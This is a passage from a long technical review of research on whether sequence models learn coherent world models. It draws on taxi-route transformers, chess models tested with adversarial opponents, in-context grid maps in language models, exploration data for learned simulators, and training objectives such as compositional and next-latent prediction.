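| Street connections recovered by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the exact legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

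The first row reports a different measure from the one Vafa and colleagues used, so it doesn't necessarily contradict their finding that a probe identified the current intersection for more than 90% of examples in all three models. The original study averaged accuracy over examples, so frequently visited intersections carried more weight. The new study counts the intersections that the method reads correctly on at least 90% of visits. A method that was right on 89% of visits to every intersection would score 89% by the original measure and zero by the new one.

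The methods of reading the activations also differ. Vafa and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last layer to find the combination of activations that best separates the intersections. Beckmann and colleagues compared activations with simple averages at the best layer for each model. When they tried both methods on the shortest-path model, a trained probe was 92.3% accurate, close to the original 91%, and the averages were 53.9% accurate.

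The shortest-path model contains much information about the taxi's location, so the figure of 12.7% does not mean that it has learned only an eighth of the map. But it lacks a representation of each intersection that stays the same from ride to ride. One likely reason is that a driver on a shortest route needs to know the next turn towards a particular destination, so the model has less use for a representation that all destinations share. Teleportation succeeded 20.5% of the time with the directions found by the trained probe and 35.5% with the averages, so information that is easy to read from the model does not always guide its next move.

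The original compression and distinction tests gave the goal-directed models random histories, which were unfamiliar to them. This comparison avoids that weakness because the researchers decoded positions from new rides of the kind each model had trained on, and the large gap remained. The models still differ in data and size, so the result strengthens the case for the random-walk dataset as a whole but doesn't show that its randomness caused the gap.

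### Language models that form a map and fail to use it

General language models can also have a representation without using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models random walks in which unrelated words stood for positions on a hidden line or grid. They call a representation deployable if it causally affects the model's response to a given context, and inert otherwise.

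As a walk continued, distances between the models' activations for different words increasingly matched the distances between those words' positions on the hidden grid. The four open models could usually continue the walk correctly when it appeared at the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk appeared in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the reply. The grid's layout was at least as clear in the activations in the second case, so a poorer map cannot explain the difference.

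In a harder task, the models had to apply a rule to the grid. The prompt gave a walk, then several pairs of words that followed the rule (for example, the second word was two positions below the first), and then a new word to pair by the same rule. The open models reached about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some of them exceeded 75%, which means they could learn the rule but had trouble applying it to a layout they had inferred. The activations for the same words also reflected the grid less faithfully in the pairs than in the walk.

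Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given explicit coordinates, the two models tested this way solved the task almost perfectly. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, these two often, but not always, recognized a grid, so some of their errors probably came from failing to form the map at all.

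These experiments make the explanation for the taxi model more plausible by showing that a model can have accurate activations and still perform poorly. But the mechanism is different, because the taxi model learned one city during training and loses its position on long rides, while the language models learned a temporary layout from a prompt and failed to carry it over to a new part of the prompt.

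### How much of the dispute is about the word "model"

The taxi model still fails Vafa and colleagues' behavioural definition because it sometimes accepts illegal moves. Li and colleagues explicitly distinguish their definition from behavioural ones. A readable position that the model causally uses could therefore satisfy it, within the limits of approximation, despite those moves. To this extent, both sides can accept the same results and disagree only about what to call them.

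Beckmann and Queloz had already argued against yes-or-no debates about whether AI systems understand. The taxi study similarly proposes asking what a model represents and when it uses those representations reliably, rather than whether it has a world model. This is more informative than one verdict, but it does not settle whether the taxi model fails because of an incoherent map or poor tracking on a good one. The repair experiment supports the second explanation for most of the illegal stress rides.

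Defenders of the behavioural view can still reasonably reply that an automaton is more than a map, because it also assigns every history to a state. A network that assigns a long ride to the wrong intersection fails at part of this, even if its directions for the intersections are accurate. On this view, the model is close to unified on short rides to nearby goals but much less so on long rides to distant ones.

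The original map drawings also partly count against blaming unusual rides, because they were incoherent even for trips like those in training. But the drawings of such trips used 50,000 rides, so even a 2% error rate would give the program 1,000 invalid rides from which it could draw false streets. Rare errors could therefore fill a drawing with false streets even if the underlying map were correct.

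The cause of an illegal turn matters little to someone who needs reliable directions, but it matters more to a scientist who hopes to extract unknown structure from a model. The new study offers that scientist less help than it might seem to, because the researchers used the real map to label each visit before averaging the activations, and to train the street probes. A scientist without such a map could not repeat these steps.

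The study is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to respond to it or replicate it. It covers one city with a finite number of states and fixed rules, and most of the detailed analysis is of one network. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more rides that remain far from their goals after many moves. If poor tracking is the main problem, such training should raise the compression score for distant goals and make detours less damaging. If neither happened while the position remained easy to decode, the case that the model has an accurate map but uses it unreliably would be much weaker.

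## Whether randomness, coverage or quantity of data does the work

The Othello and taxi results don't fully separate the effect of randomness from the effects of coverage and quantity. The comparison is fairer in chess, where Balogh and Jelasity trained networks of the same size on random and curated games, including two collections with equal numbers of games. Their results, published in February 2026, partly favour the curated games.

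### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Toshniwal and colleagues in 2022 and Adam Karvonen in 2024 trained language models on lists of chess moves. They argued from the models' predictions and from probes that the models had learned world models that matched the rules. Balogh and Jelasity later reused games from both projects but searched for counterexamples instead of measuring average accuracy.

In the test, an adversary plays white and the sequence model plays black, always choosing its most probable move. Each model plays 1,000 games, each starting with a different ten-move opening from the model's own training data. The adversary must play legal moves, and it succeeds if the model replies with an illegal move or predicts the end of a game that is not over. One success proves the model is not sound, and the test does not need the probability threshold that made the taxi scores hard to interpret.

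After a game s, the adversary picks the legal move a with the highest score f(s, a). The strongest adversary uses

f(s, a) = max M(b | s, a), taken over all illegal replies b,

where M is the probability that the model gives to a reply. In other words, it tries out every legal move and plays the one after which some illegal reply looks most attractive to the model. A much simpler adversary moves at random. A third plays the move that the model considers least likely, as in Vafa and colleagues' hardest detour test, and it did only about as well as random moves. Detours can therefore miss faults that a targeted search finds.

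The table shows results for ordinary next-token training. The search column uses a variant of the strongest adversary that maximizes the total probability of all illegal replies.

| Training games | Tokens | Legal moves on test games | Games with an error, random opponent | Games with an error, search | Average moves after the opening, random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 98 million | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100% | 79 |
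| 2 million random | 392 million | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 93 |
| 10 million random | 1.96 billion | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% | 107 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 76 million | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100% | 65 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 1.30 billion | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% | 52 |
| 16 million human | 2.31 billion | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% | 50 |

None of the models is sound, though more data of the same kind helps. Quantity cannot explain the difference between models trained on the two kinds of data. The high-quality collection has 22% fewer tokens than the random collection with the same number of games, because its games are shorter, and the Stockfish collection has a third fewer tokens than the largest random one. In both comparisons, the model trained on less data made errors in fewer games against a random opponent. The pattern was similar when the experiment was repeated with Llama, another transformer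 design. A random opponent forced errors in 70.3% of games for the model trained on 10 million random games and 22.9% for the one trained on human games.

### Why the chess results seem to conflict with the others

The chess test measures only soundness, which even the driver who always goes clockwise achieves. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model accepts every legal continuation. In a separate comparison, Balogh and Jelasity checked the moves to which each model gave at least 1% probability against the legal moves. The models trained on random games did better on this measure, as in Othello and Manhattan. Part of that advantage follows from the data, though, because even a perfect predictor of human play would give less than 1% to many legal moves that people avoid.

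The adversarial test also differs in considering only the model's top choice, which favours models with peaked predictions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among. Most chess moves consist of two tokens, one for the starting square and one for the destination, so squaring the perplexity per token gives about 33 options per move for the model trained on 10 million random games and about 5 for the one trained on human games. An illegal move can therefore be the first model's top choice even if the model gives it a probability of only a few per cent, while in the second model it usually needs a much higher probability.

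When the researchers instead sampled each token from the model's four most probable ones, the two models trained on 500,000 games made errors almost equally often, in 96.3% of games for random data and 95.4% for curated data. The larger models still differed widely, at 70.3% for random data and 24.6% for curated data. Peaked predictions therefore explain the gap between the 500,000-game models much better than the gap between the larger models.

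Game length also affects how many games contain an error, because shorter games offer fewer chances to make a mistake. The human-game model's games were less than half as long as those of the largest random-game model, presumably because a model that plays decent chess soon checkmates an aimless opponent. Dividing the share of games with an error by their average length gives about 0.63 errors per 100 moves for the random-game model and 0.21 for the human-game model, which reduces the gap from sixfold to threefold. For the two models trained on 500,000 games, the figures are 1.21 with random data and 1.26 with curated data, so the curated model's advantage disappears.

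Wrongly predicted endings also hurt the random-game models more. Counting only illegal moves against a random opponent reverses the ranking of the two smaller models, with 60.9% for random data and 72.4% for curated data. For the larger models, the figures are 9.3% for 10 million random games and 4.9% for human games, but the rates per move are nearly the same.

However, illegal moves and wrong endings don't account for all the failures. They leave 3 percentage points unexplained for the human-game model and 42 for the largest random-game model, and this gap generally grows with the length of the games. Balogh and Jelasity found that many models suddenly become unreliable once a game passes 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Many of the unexplained failures may therefore come from difficulty with long sequences rather than with the rules of chess. If so, the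 headline figures greatly exaggerate the disadvantage of random data.

The curated models also benefited from familiar openings. When each game began with 60 random legal moves instead, the strongest adversary succeeded against the human-game model in 86.4% of games, up from about 38%. An opponent playing random moves succeeded in 49.5%, up from 10.7%. Success rates rose steadily with the number of random opening moves, which is consistent with the model having learned to handle the kinds of positions people reach, not positions in general.

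This experiment does not show that random games would have produced a sounder model. The strongest adversary made the model trained on 10 million random games fail in 97.2% of games, even when they opened with random moves like those in its training data. About half of these failures were wrongly predicted endings, and most of the rest were illegal moves. A fair test would start both models from the same positions, some random and some from human games, and count errors per move.

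Two further results favour random data. When each model played both sides of a game, the model trained on 10 million random games broke a rule in 26.3% of games, compared with 42.7% for the human-game model. For the smaller models the figures were 61.6% and 76.2%. The model trained on random games was also better at predicting when a game had ended. In games that finished in checkmate or stalemate, it predicted the end after the last move and not before in 68% of cases, compared with 31% for the human-game model and 25% for the Stockfish model. Most human games end early by resignation or agreed draw, which could have lowered the human-game model's score. But the Stockfish games always end according to the rules, so resignations cannot explain the Stockfish model's even lower score.

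### The same positions with different targets

Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to predict all legal moves at once. At each position, the target gives equal probability to every square with a movable piece, then equal probability to each legal destination of the chosen piece. At the start of a game, white can move ten pieces to two squares each, so every opening move gets 1/10 × 1/2, or 5%. The input is still a list of moves from a real game, but the target no longer depends on which moves the players preferred.

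This change separates two effects of curated data. Training on human games normally limits both the positions a model sees and the moves it learns to predict from them. With the new targets, models trained on random games and models trained on curated games learn the same rule for turning a position into probabilities, and only the positions differ.

Even so, models trained on random games did better against a random opponent. With 500,000 training games, the random-data model made illegal moves in 76.2% of its games and the curated-data model in 98.9%, although the curated-data model's games were much shorter. Among the models trained on the large collections, whose games lasted about equally long, the rate was 6.2% for random games, 15.1% for human games and 17.8% for Stockfish games. This is the best evidence in the chess study that the range of positions matters, independently of the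 players' choices. It doesn't show that random positions are better in general, because a random opponent leads the game into positions like those in random training games.

For the model trained on human games, the new targets also reduced illegal moves on unseen human games from 0.15% to 0.02%. But a random opponent now forced an error in 91.4% of games, up from 10.7%, probably again because the games were longer. A model that gives every legal move a similar probability does not favor checkmate, and its games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, close to the point where these models break down. Illegal moves and wrong endings account for only about 17 of the 91 percentage points. Balogh and Jelasity regard the much longer games as a sign that these models learned the rules more consistently.

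They found little evidence that the models choose moves using the board that a probe can read from them. One adversary chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible, but it was worse than random moves at forcing illegal moves from the model trained on 10 million random games. When it succeeded, the model's move was legal on the probe's mistaken board in only 14% of cases, and illegal on that board too in the other 86%. Training a model and its probe together made the probe almost perfect with the large collections, but barely changed how often the model made illegal moves.

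These tests look for the board in the last layer, where the network may already have turned that information into a choice of move. The successful edits to the Othello and Manhattan models changed earlier layers. The chess study therefore gives good reason to distrust last-layer probes, but weaker reason to conclude that chess models don't use a board representation in any layer.

### Random actions and deliberate exploration

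In some worlds, a random agent stays near its starting point, so random play does not give broad coverage and deliberate exploration gives very different data.

Research on learned simulators makes this distinction clear. A learned simulator predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. Its input is usually an image of the world, so it does not have to infer a hidden state from a list of moves, as a sequence model does. However, its training data must still show what each action does.

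Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, express this requirement as the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, given the current state S:

I(A; S′ | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, S′).

The first term is how unpredictable the action is, and the second is how unpredictable it remains once the next state is known. If each action leads to a different state, as on the small street grid, the second term is zero. For a driver whose choice depends only on the current junction, the measure then equals the policy entropy. If many actions do nothing, such as walking into a wall, random behaviour has high entropy but little influence on the next state.

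When an expert almost always takes the same action in a given state, a simulator can predict the next state without using the action. Trained on few expert demonstrations, Bateman and colleagues' simulator ignored the command and predicted something close to the expert's success. More expert data reduced the problem. Bateman and colleagues also prove that the benefit a simulator gets from knowing the action cannot exceed the mutual information in the behaviour used to evaluate it. Evaluating a simulator on expert behaviour therefore gives little evidence of whether it has learned the effects of actions. The proof leaves open whether a simulator trained on experts could extrapolate correctly to actions that experts avoid.

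The researchers' remedy is to collect data where actions have distinguishable effects that the existing dataset covers poorly. In a simulated robot task, a simulator trained on 3,000 expert demonstrations plus 500 such episodes followed commands to the robot's hand as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes. Quantity can therefore compensate for narrow behaviour, but it takes far more data. Neither approach requires uniformly random actions, and the best way to collect data depended on the situations in which the researchers later tested the simulator.

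*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (Savov, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) directly compares random and deliberate exploration in video games. The researchers first trained a simulator on random play from many games, then trained an agent to seek out situations in which the simulator was uncertain. The agent's reward was the entropy of the simulator's predictions in the most uncertain quarter of the picture. For each of three games, the researchers trained one copy of the simulator further on 10,000 sessions of random play and another on 10,000 sessions of the agent's play.

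The measure of control was the difference between the simulator's accuracy when given the true action and its accuracy when given a random one. A larger difference means that the predicted picture depends more on the right action.

| Game | Control after random play | Control after exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Island II | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Super Mario Bros | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Smurfs | 0.69 | 2.06 |

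The exploring agent had learned to move forward and get past obstacles, so it saw parts of the games that random play seldom reached. However, the test favoured its data, because the test sessions came from agents trained to earn points, which also advance through the levels. In another experiment, Savov and colleagues found that data from a points-seeking agent gave better control than data from random play in the game CoinRun (1.89 compared with 0.70), again on test sessions from a points-seeking agent. Goal-directed behaviour can evidently improve coverage when no other behaviour gets far into a game.

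The box-pushing experiment in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* gives a similar result. Agents solved 59.8% of the puzzles after preliminary training on their own play, but only 20.2% after preliminary training on random actions. Agents that went straight to reward training with the same description of the board solved 52.7%, so the random data made them worse. The gap was smaller when agents had eight attempts at each puzzle. They then solved 69.5% of puzzles at least once after training on their own play and 50.0% after training on random actions. Some of the harm may therefore come from the agents acting less reliably, rather than from what they had learned about the puzzles.

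The puzzle, Sokoban, is hard to explore with random actions because a player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner usually stays there. The agents with the better preliminary training visited fewer states than agents trained only for reward, but far more of the states that lead to a solution. Ranking the two groups by the number of states visited would have put them in the wrong order. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

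Random exploration works well in some settings. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, trained a planner on random walks through mazes and report that it could find long routes to new goals. The planner learns how likely a walk is to get from one place to another within different numbers of steps. The probabilities for few steps show how far apart nearby places are, including detours around walls, and those for many steps show which regions connect. Because random walks spread slowly, the method needs a lot of data, and the researchers used 4 million steps for their main mazes.

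For a task where a robot moves a cube, Kong and colleagues instead used expert data or a mixture of expert and noisy data. This makes sense because a random walker in a maze can undo almost any step and will eventually go everywhere, whereas random arm movements rarely pick up a cube.

The case for deliberate exploration is older than these studies. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Yarats and colleagues collected data with agents that explored without a task, then added rewards for particular tasks. Ordinary reinforcement-learning methods could learn the tasks from these fixed datasets. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) examines agents that learn inside a simulator trained on fixed data. These agents learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, then reach unfamiliar states in the real environment and fail. The paper attributes these failures to poor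 coverage of states and proposes exploratory data or data from the agent itself as remedies. For simulators that describe a world in text, *From Word to World* (2025) reports that expert data alone are not enough when a different agent uses the simulator, and that data from a mixture of agents help.

In these studies, useful data contain varied actions in the states that matter later. Random actions easily produce such data in Othello, in a maze, and on a street map with random starting points. They produce much less in a platform game or a puzzle with irreversible moves.

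### The missing matched experiment

To isolate the effect of randomness, an experiment would have to vary only the policy entropy and hold token count, model size and state coverage fixed. In each study so far, at least one other factor also differs.

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) holds the amount of data constant. For each of two robot tasks, the researchers combined 200 expert demonstrations with 1,000 episodes from either an early or a late version of the same robot policy. The early version behaved in more varied ways. The simulator trained with its episodes made smaller errors on unseen episodes than the one trained with the late version's, however far ahead they predicted. Both simulators had the same design and fixed image encoder, so neither the amount of data nor the architecture explains the difference. But the early policy also visited different states, so the comparison does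 not separate the effect of more varied actions from the effect of different states.

Baumgartner and colleagues gave all their models the same architecture and a million training examples, but the sequences differed in length and the models made between 2 and 32 passes through the data. Among the models trained to find shortest paths, the one first given tours that visit every junction exactly once scored 3.6% on straight paths across a larger grid. After further training with random walks as context, it scored 78%. Both versions had the same task, which makes this a better comparison than one with the random-walk model. However, the further-trained version also had 20 more passes and was given walks of many lengths, whereas the tours always had 16 junctions.

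The closest theoretical treatment comes from Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*. In their simplified world, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise:

z′ = Az + Ba + ξ.

In the theory, the state has the same normal distribution whichever behaviour produced the data, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of how much the action varies once the state is known. If the action varies in every direction, and the true state is easier to predict than any distorted version of it, the best possible simulator recovers the state and the effects of actions, up to a rotation of the coordinates.

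A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong when the action hardly varies. Suppose the agent chooses a = Kz + e, where e is a random part with variance ρ. A simulator that overestimates the effect of actions by δ can hide the mistake by lowering its estimate of A by δK. Its remaining error is then

(A − δK)z + (B + δ)a − (Az + Ba) = δ(a − Kz) = δe.

The average squared error on the training data is δ²ρ. When the model predicts the effect of changing the agent's usual action by one unit, its squared error is δ². With ρ = 0.01, this is 100 times the training error. The example agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result that such errors can grow in inverse proportion to the weakest variation in the actions.

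This gives a precise reason for training data to contain some random choice in every state. But the simulator in this theory receives the action and a full observation of the state, and its world has no discrete moves and no illegal moves. The result doesn't establish whether a sequence model merges histories.

Defining the experiment raises a further difficulty for sequence models. If the driver's choice depends only on the current state, then how often each move occurs in each state determines the policy entropy. Entropy can vary while those frequencies stay fixed only if the driver's choices also depend on something else, such as the direction of arrival.

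The eight-junction grid allows such a design. The driver from the introduction follows one fixed tour along every street in both directions. At each junction, this tour pairs every direction of arrival with a different direction of departure. If the driver instead follows the tour with probability 1 − ε and otherwise chooses evenly among the legal moves, each of the 20 directed moves still makes up 5% of the data in the long run for any ε, but the entropy changes with ε.

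| Share of random choices, ε | Share of each directed move | Entropy, bits per move | Approximate number of typical 20-move histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 1 for each starting point on the tour |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.37 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.08 | 3 million |
| 1 | 5% | 1.35 | 140 million |

The last column, 2 to the power of 20 times the entropy, is only a rough guide for such short rides. It shows how the experiment would vary the number of different histories that lead to the same junction while keeping every street equally common.

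Researchers could train identical networks on equal numbers of tokens for several values of ε, then repeat this with more data. The compression test would have to compare histories that share their last move as well as their junction, because the best prediction depends on both when ε is below 1. The threshold for accepting a move would have to be lower than ε/3, the probability of the rarest legal moves. To avoid favouring one kind of training, the researchers would also need to test every network on the same histories and report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar ones. A larger map would be better, since a network could memorize eight junctions.

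If randomness matters in itself, compression scores should rise with ε even when the coverage of streets stays the same. The argument from economy predicts this, because a higher ε would mean that more histories lead to each junction. If the scores stay flat above some small value of ε, a little randomness is enough, and the advantage of random walks in Manhattan came mainly from coverage or quantity. Researchers could separate the effects of coverage and quantity by fixing ε and making some streets rarer without changing the number of tokens.

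## Whether the training objective matters more than the data

Most of the comparisons so far changed the training sequences and kept the objective. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, instead trained every network on random paths through small artificial worlds and changed only the objective, by varying how much of each path the network could use to make a prediction. For three kinds of rule, this change raised accuracy on moves that never occurred in training from chance to about 96%.

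### Inferring moves that never appear

Each world has 1,024 states and a few actions, and every action leads from any state to exactly one state. The researchers chose the destinations at random, subject to one rule that holds in every state. In an inverse world, the action R always undoes the action L. In other worlds, two actions give the same result in either order (commutativity), one action has the same result as two others taken in succession (composition), or repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the starting state (periodicity).

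A transition is a state, an action and the state it leads to. Detkov and Thomson held out 5% of the transitions and built the training paths by choosing uniformly among the remaining ones at every step. Anyone who knew the rule could work out all the held-out transitions from the ones in the paths.

For example, a world might have four states, numbered 0 to 3, arranged in a circle so that 0 and 3 are neighbours. L moves one place down and R moves one place up. If the paths include L from 2 to 1 but never R from 1, then based on the observed transitions alone, R from 1 could lead to any state. But since R undoes L, R from 1 must lead to 2.

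Most of the training paths have two actions. In next-state training, the network predicts each state from everything before it, including the previous state. On the path that starts at 3 and takes L twice, the network is given 2 as the result of the first L and then predicts 1 as the result of the second. Compositional training has the same targets but hides the intermediate state, so the network must predict 1 from "3, L, L". To do this, it has to compute where the first action leads and apply the second action to the result.

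Networks trained to predict the next state learned all the observed transitions but stayed at chance on the missing ones, except in a trivial world where two actions always do the same thing. In the inverse world, the transformer correctly predicted 0.4% of about 102 missing transitions, or less than one on average. It did no better with 17 times as many parameters, in a world eight times as large, or with twice as much training. Compositional training averaged 96% on inverse, commutative and composition rules, and it worked for both recurrent networks and transformers.

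The loss accounts for the failure. A network that always sees the current state can treat the world as a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. The entry for R from 1 never affects the loss, so training does not correct a wrong answer there. In 64% of the errors under next-state training, averaged over the worlds and architectures, the network gave the destination of a different action from the same state, such as answering 0 for R from 1 when 0 is where L leads.

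The rule is more useful to a network when the intermediate state is hidden. Many training paths take R and then L and must end where they began, so a representation in which the two actions cancel out would help with all of them and would also let the network predict the missing moves. This mechanism is plausible, but the accuracy scores do not test it directly. The rule also took much longer to learn than the data. In the inverse world, the transformer had learned every observed transition after 1,200 training steps but needed about 16,000 to predict half of the missing ones.

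Compositional training failed completely on periodic rules. The researchers tested actions that return to the start after three, four or five repetitions. Paths had one to eight actions, and many were long enough to contain the whole loop, so short paths cannot explain the failure. Exceptions to a rule also lowered accuracy. In a family tree where every parent has one child, "child" exactly undoes "parent", and accuracy was 99%. It fell to 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, and to 13% when the chance was 50%.

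### When one inference depends on another

A driver can work out some missing moves only after working out others. Suppose a driver on the eight-junction street grid knows all the eastbound moves and the move south from junction 1 to junction 5, and also knows that east and south lead to the same place in either order. From junction 1, south then east leads to 6, so east then south must too, which means that south from 2 leads to 6. The driver needs that move to work out that south from 3 leads to 7, and needs the move from 3 to work out that south from 4 leads to 8.

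Detkov and Thomson define a transition's proof depth as the number of rounds of inference needed to derive it. In the 5% experiments, every missing transition had a depth of one. The researchers built a separate commutative world, held out 10% of its transitions at depths of one to eight, and trained for ten times as many steps. With two-action paths, compositional training reached 95% accuracy at depth one, but 49% at depth two, 15% at depth three and 5% at depth four. Next-state training failed at every depth.

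Longer paths improved accuracy, which rose to 95% at depth two with four actions per path but levelled off at roughly 20% for the deepest transitions. The networks also learned the transitions in order of depth, and only 3% of their correct inferences came before they had inferred the transitions those inferences depended on.

These results show that covering the observed moves is different from inferring the unseen ones. A random path through the observed transitions visits them without favouring any goal, but it doesn't reveal the unobserved ones. The argument for exploratory data avoids this problem because random games of Othello or random routes through Manhattan eventually include every legal move, so a network that added a move it hadn't seen would probably be wrong. In Detkov and Thomson's worlds, by contrast, every action is possible everywhere, and the only unknown is where an unseen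 one leads.

Unlike networks given next-state training, the taxi and Othello networks never saw the intermediate intersections or boards, so they already had to combine moves internally, as in compositional training. They predicted moves instead of states, but the failure of next-state training is not evidence that they were unable to learn a rule.

The effect also appeared outside the artificial worlds. In a simulated home, networks learned to predict what a camera would show after it moved. Hiding the intermediate image raised accuracy from 50% to 83% on missing views that followed from an inverse rule, and from 51% to 93% on those that followed from a commutative rule. A baseline that shifted the pixels of the current image scored 41% and 44%, respectively. The rules held only about 80% of the time because furniture blocks some movements. The researchers tested the networks away from obstacles,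 so the scores don't show whether the networks wrongly applied the rules where something was in the way.

The researchers also fine-tuned language models on facts about 512 renamed people. Sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" name Ines, the person in the middle, while "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" leaves her out. Models trained on the first kind of sentence inferred about 1% of the missing facts. Those trained on the second kind inferred 45% of the missing facts that followed from an inverse rule, such as successor and predecessor, and 73% of those about grandparents. The 73% figure overstates how much the models inferred, because "parent's parent" comes close to stating who the grandparent is. When Detkov and Thomson removed the equivalent paths from an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%.

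### Predicting the next internal state

The taxi data don't include labels for the current intersection, so a network can't be trained on them to predict it directly. Teoh and colleagues instead train the network to predict its own activations, a method they call next-latent prediction.

Let hₜ be the activations in the transformer's last layer after t tokens. A small additional network g receives hₜ and the next token and predicts hₜ₊₁. If a taxi is at junction 2 and goes south, g has to predict the transformer's activations at junction 6. Because g does not receive the earlier turns, hₜ must contain whatever the prediction requires. Ordinary training does not impose this requirement on hₜ.

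The full loss is

L = L_token + λ₁ L_latent + λ₂ L_KL.

L_token is the usual cross-entropy loss. L_latent measures the distance between the predicted and actual activations, and L_KL compares the next-token probabilities that the two sets of activations produce. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the added terms. On the taxi data, the researchers applied g repeatedly to predict up to eight steps ahead. After training, the transformer works without g.

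Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token predictions and g's predictions are both perfect, hₜ is a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the history that matters for the future. Intuitively, hₜ is enough to predict the future one token at a time. The activations hₜ give the probabilities of the next token, g turns hₜ and that token into the next activations, and these give the probabilities of the token after that.

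However, the theorem does not guarantee that histories merge. Activations that stored the entire list of turns would also meet both conditions, since g would only have to add the latest turn to the list. If the network merges histories, the cause must be its limited capacity or what is easiest to learn, as in the argument from random play.

The researchers trained four transformers on the random walks through Manhattan. They used ordinary training, next-latent prediction, and two methods that predict several future tokens. One of these two, JTP, is also meant to produce belief states.

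| Objective | Valid rides | Compression score | Effective dimensions | Rides completed with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160 | 85% |
| Multiple tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 58 | 95% |
| JTP | 97.1% | 0.32 | 216 | 87% |
| Next latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 53 | 95% |

Next-latent prediction did best or tied for best on every measure, but its lead in compression was modest. Ordinary multi-token prediction used almost as few dimensions and was just as robust to random detours, yet it scored no higher than next-token training on compression. A network with compact activations may therefore still treat equivalent histories differently. JTP halved the compression score, so an objective with a good theoretical motivation can also worsen results.

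### A better street map with similar driving

Beckmann and colleagues examined the internals of the next-token and next-latent networks. The two have the same architecture, and each trained on the same random walks for six passes, or about 28 billion tokens in total. This comparison is therefore much better controlled than the ones between datasets, although it involves only one network for each objective.

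| Measurement | Next token | Next latent |
|---|---|---|
| Street connections recovered by probes | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Intersections that pass most teleportation trials | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed with adversarial detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression score | 0.523 | 0.556 |
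| Steps with a wrong intersection strongest | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Wrong intersections corrected within five moves | 91.2% | 77.4% |

The clearest gain from next-latent training is in the street information that probes can read from the network. This fits the objective, since predicting the next activations from the current ones and a turn requires information about where that turn leads. But the next-token network did better on the causal test of street connections. It ranked the correct next intersection in the top five for 39.7% of streets, compared with 17.5% for the next-latent network. Beckmann and colleagues distrust that test, so the evidence for better streets rests on the probes, which don't show that the network uses the information.

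Driving improved by only one percentage point in the detour test, which would be within the noise for 1,000 rides, the number the researchers used in another detour experiment. Their detours always took the least likely legal move, while those of Teoh and colleagues were random, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

The last two rows of the table suggest why a better street map made so little difference. The next-latent network lost its place less than half as often but was less likely to recover. Multiplying each network's error rate by the share of errors it did not correct gives about 5 lasting errors per 10,000 steps for both. This is a rough estimate, because the recovery rate leaves out some rides that ended early. It fits the view that most illegal moves happen because the network loses track of the taxi's position, not because its street map has gaps.

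### Predicting several moves ahead

Training a network to predict several future moves should encourage it to merge histories with the same future, but it can also make the network link states that aren't connected. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* demonstrates this with a tiny model and two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model was trained to predict only the next state, it learned the four observed steps. When it was also trained to predict the state after that, it strengthened a step from A to D, which never occurs. C and D both lead to E, so the model can lower its loss on predicting E two steps after A by going through either.

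The effect was small but measurable on an artificial street network with 100 junctions. Networks trained to predict one move assigned 0.2% of their probability to illegal moves in the test cases, compared with 1.1% for networks trained to predict four moves. The proposed remedy adds two terms to the loss. One pulls the network's representation of a future step towards the activations it has when it reaches that step, and the other pulls it towards the representation of the correct token. This reduced the probability assigned to illegal moves to 0.6%.

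The researchers then trained networks on the shortest-path taxi rides. Predicting eight moves with the remedy raised their compression measure from 0.108 to 0.143 compared with next-token training. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the share of completed rides rose from 69.2% to 73.3%. Both gains are only about two standard errors. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, and recall stayed at about 0.2. The network became slightly better at merging histories, but a larger share of the distinctions it made between states were false.

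These results help fill a gap, since Teoh and colleagues used only random walks in their taxi experiments. If the objective were the main obstacle, a better one should have greatly improved the networks trained on shortest routes. With this objective, their distinction recall was only a fifth of the 1.00 that the original random-walk network reached with ordinary next-token training. Next-latent prediction might do better on shortest routes, but neither of the studies that used it on taxi rides tested this.

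### What carries over to a new task

A network that can predict the next move without the full state may still need it for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this with an inductive-bias probe. They train the network further on a small dataset and examine how it generalizes, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations.

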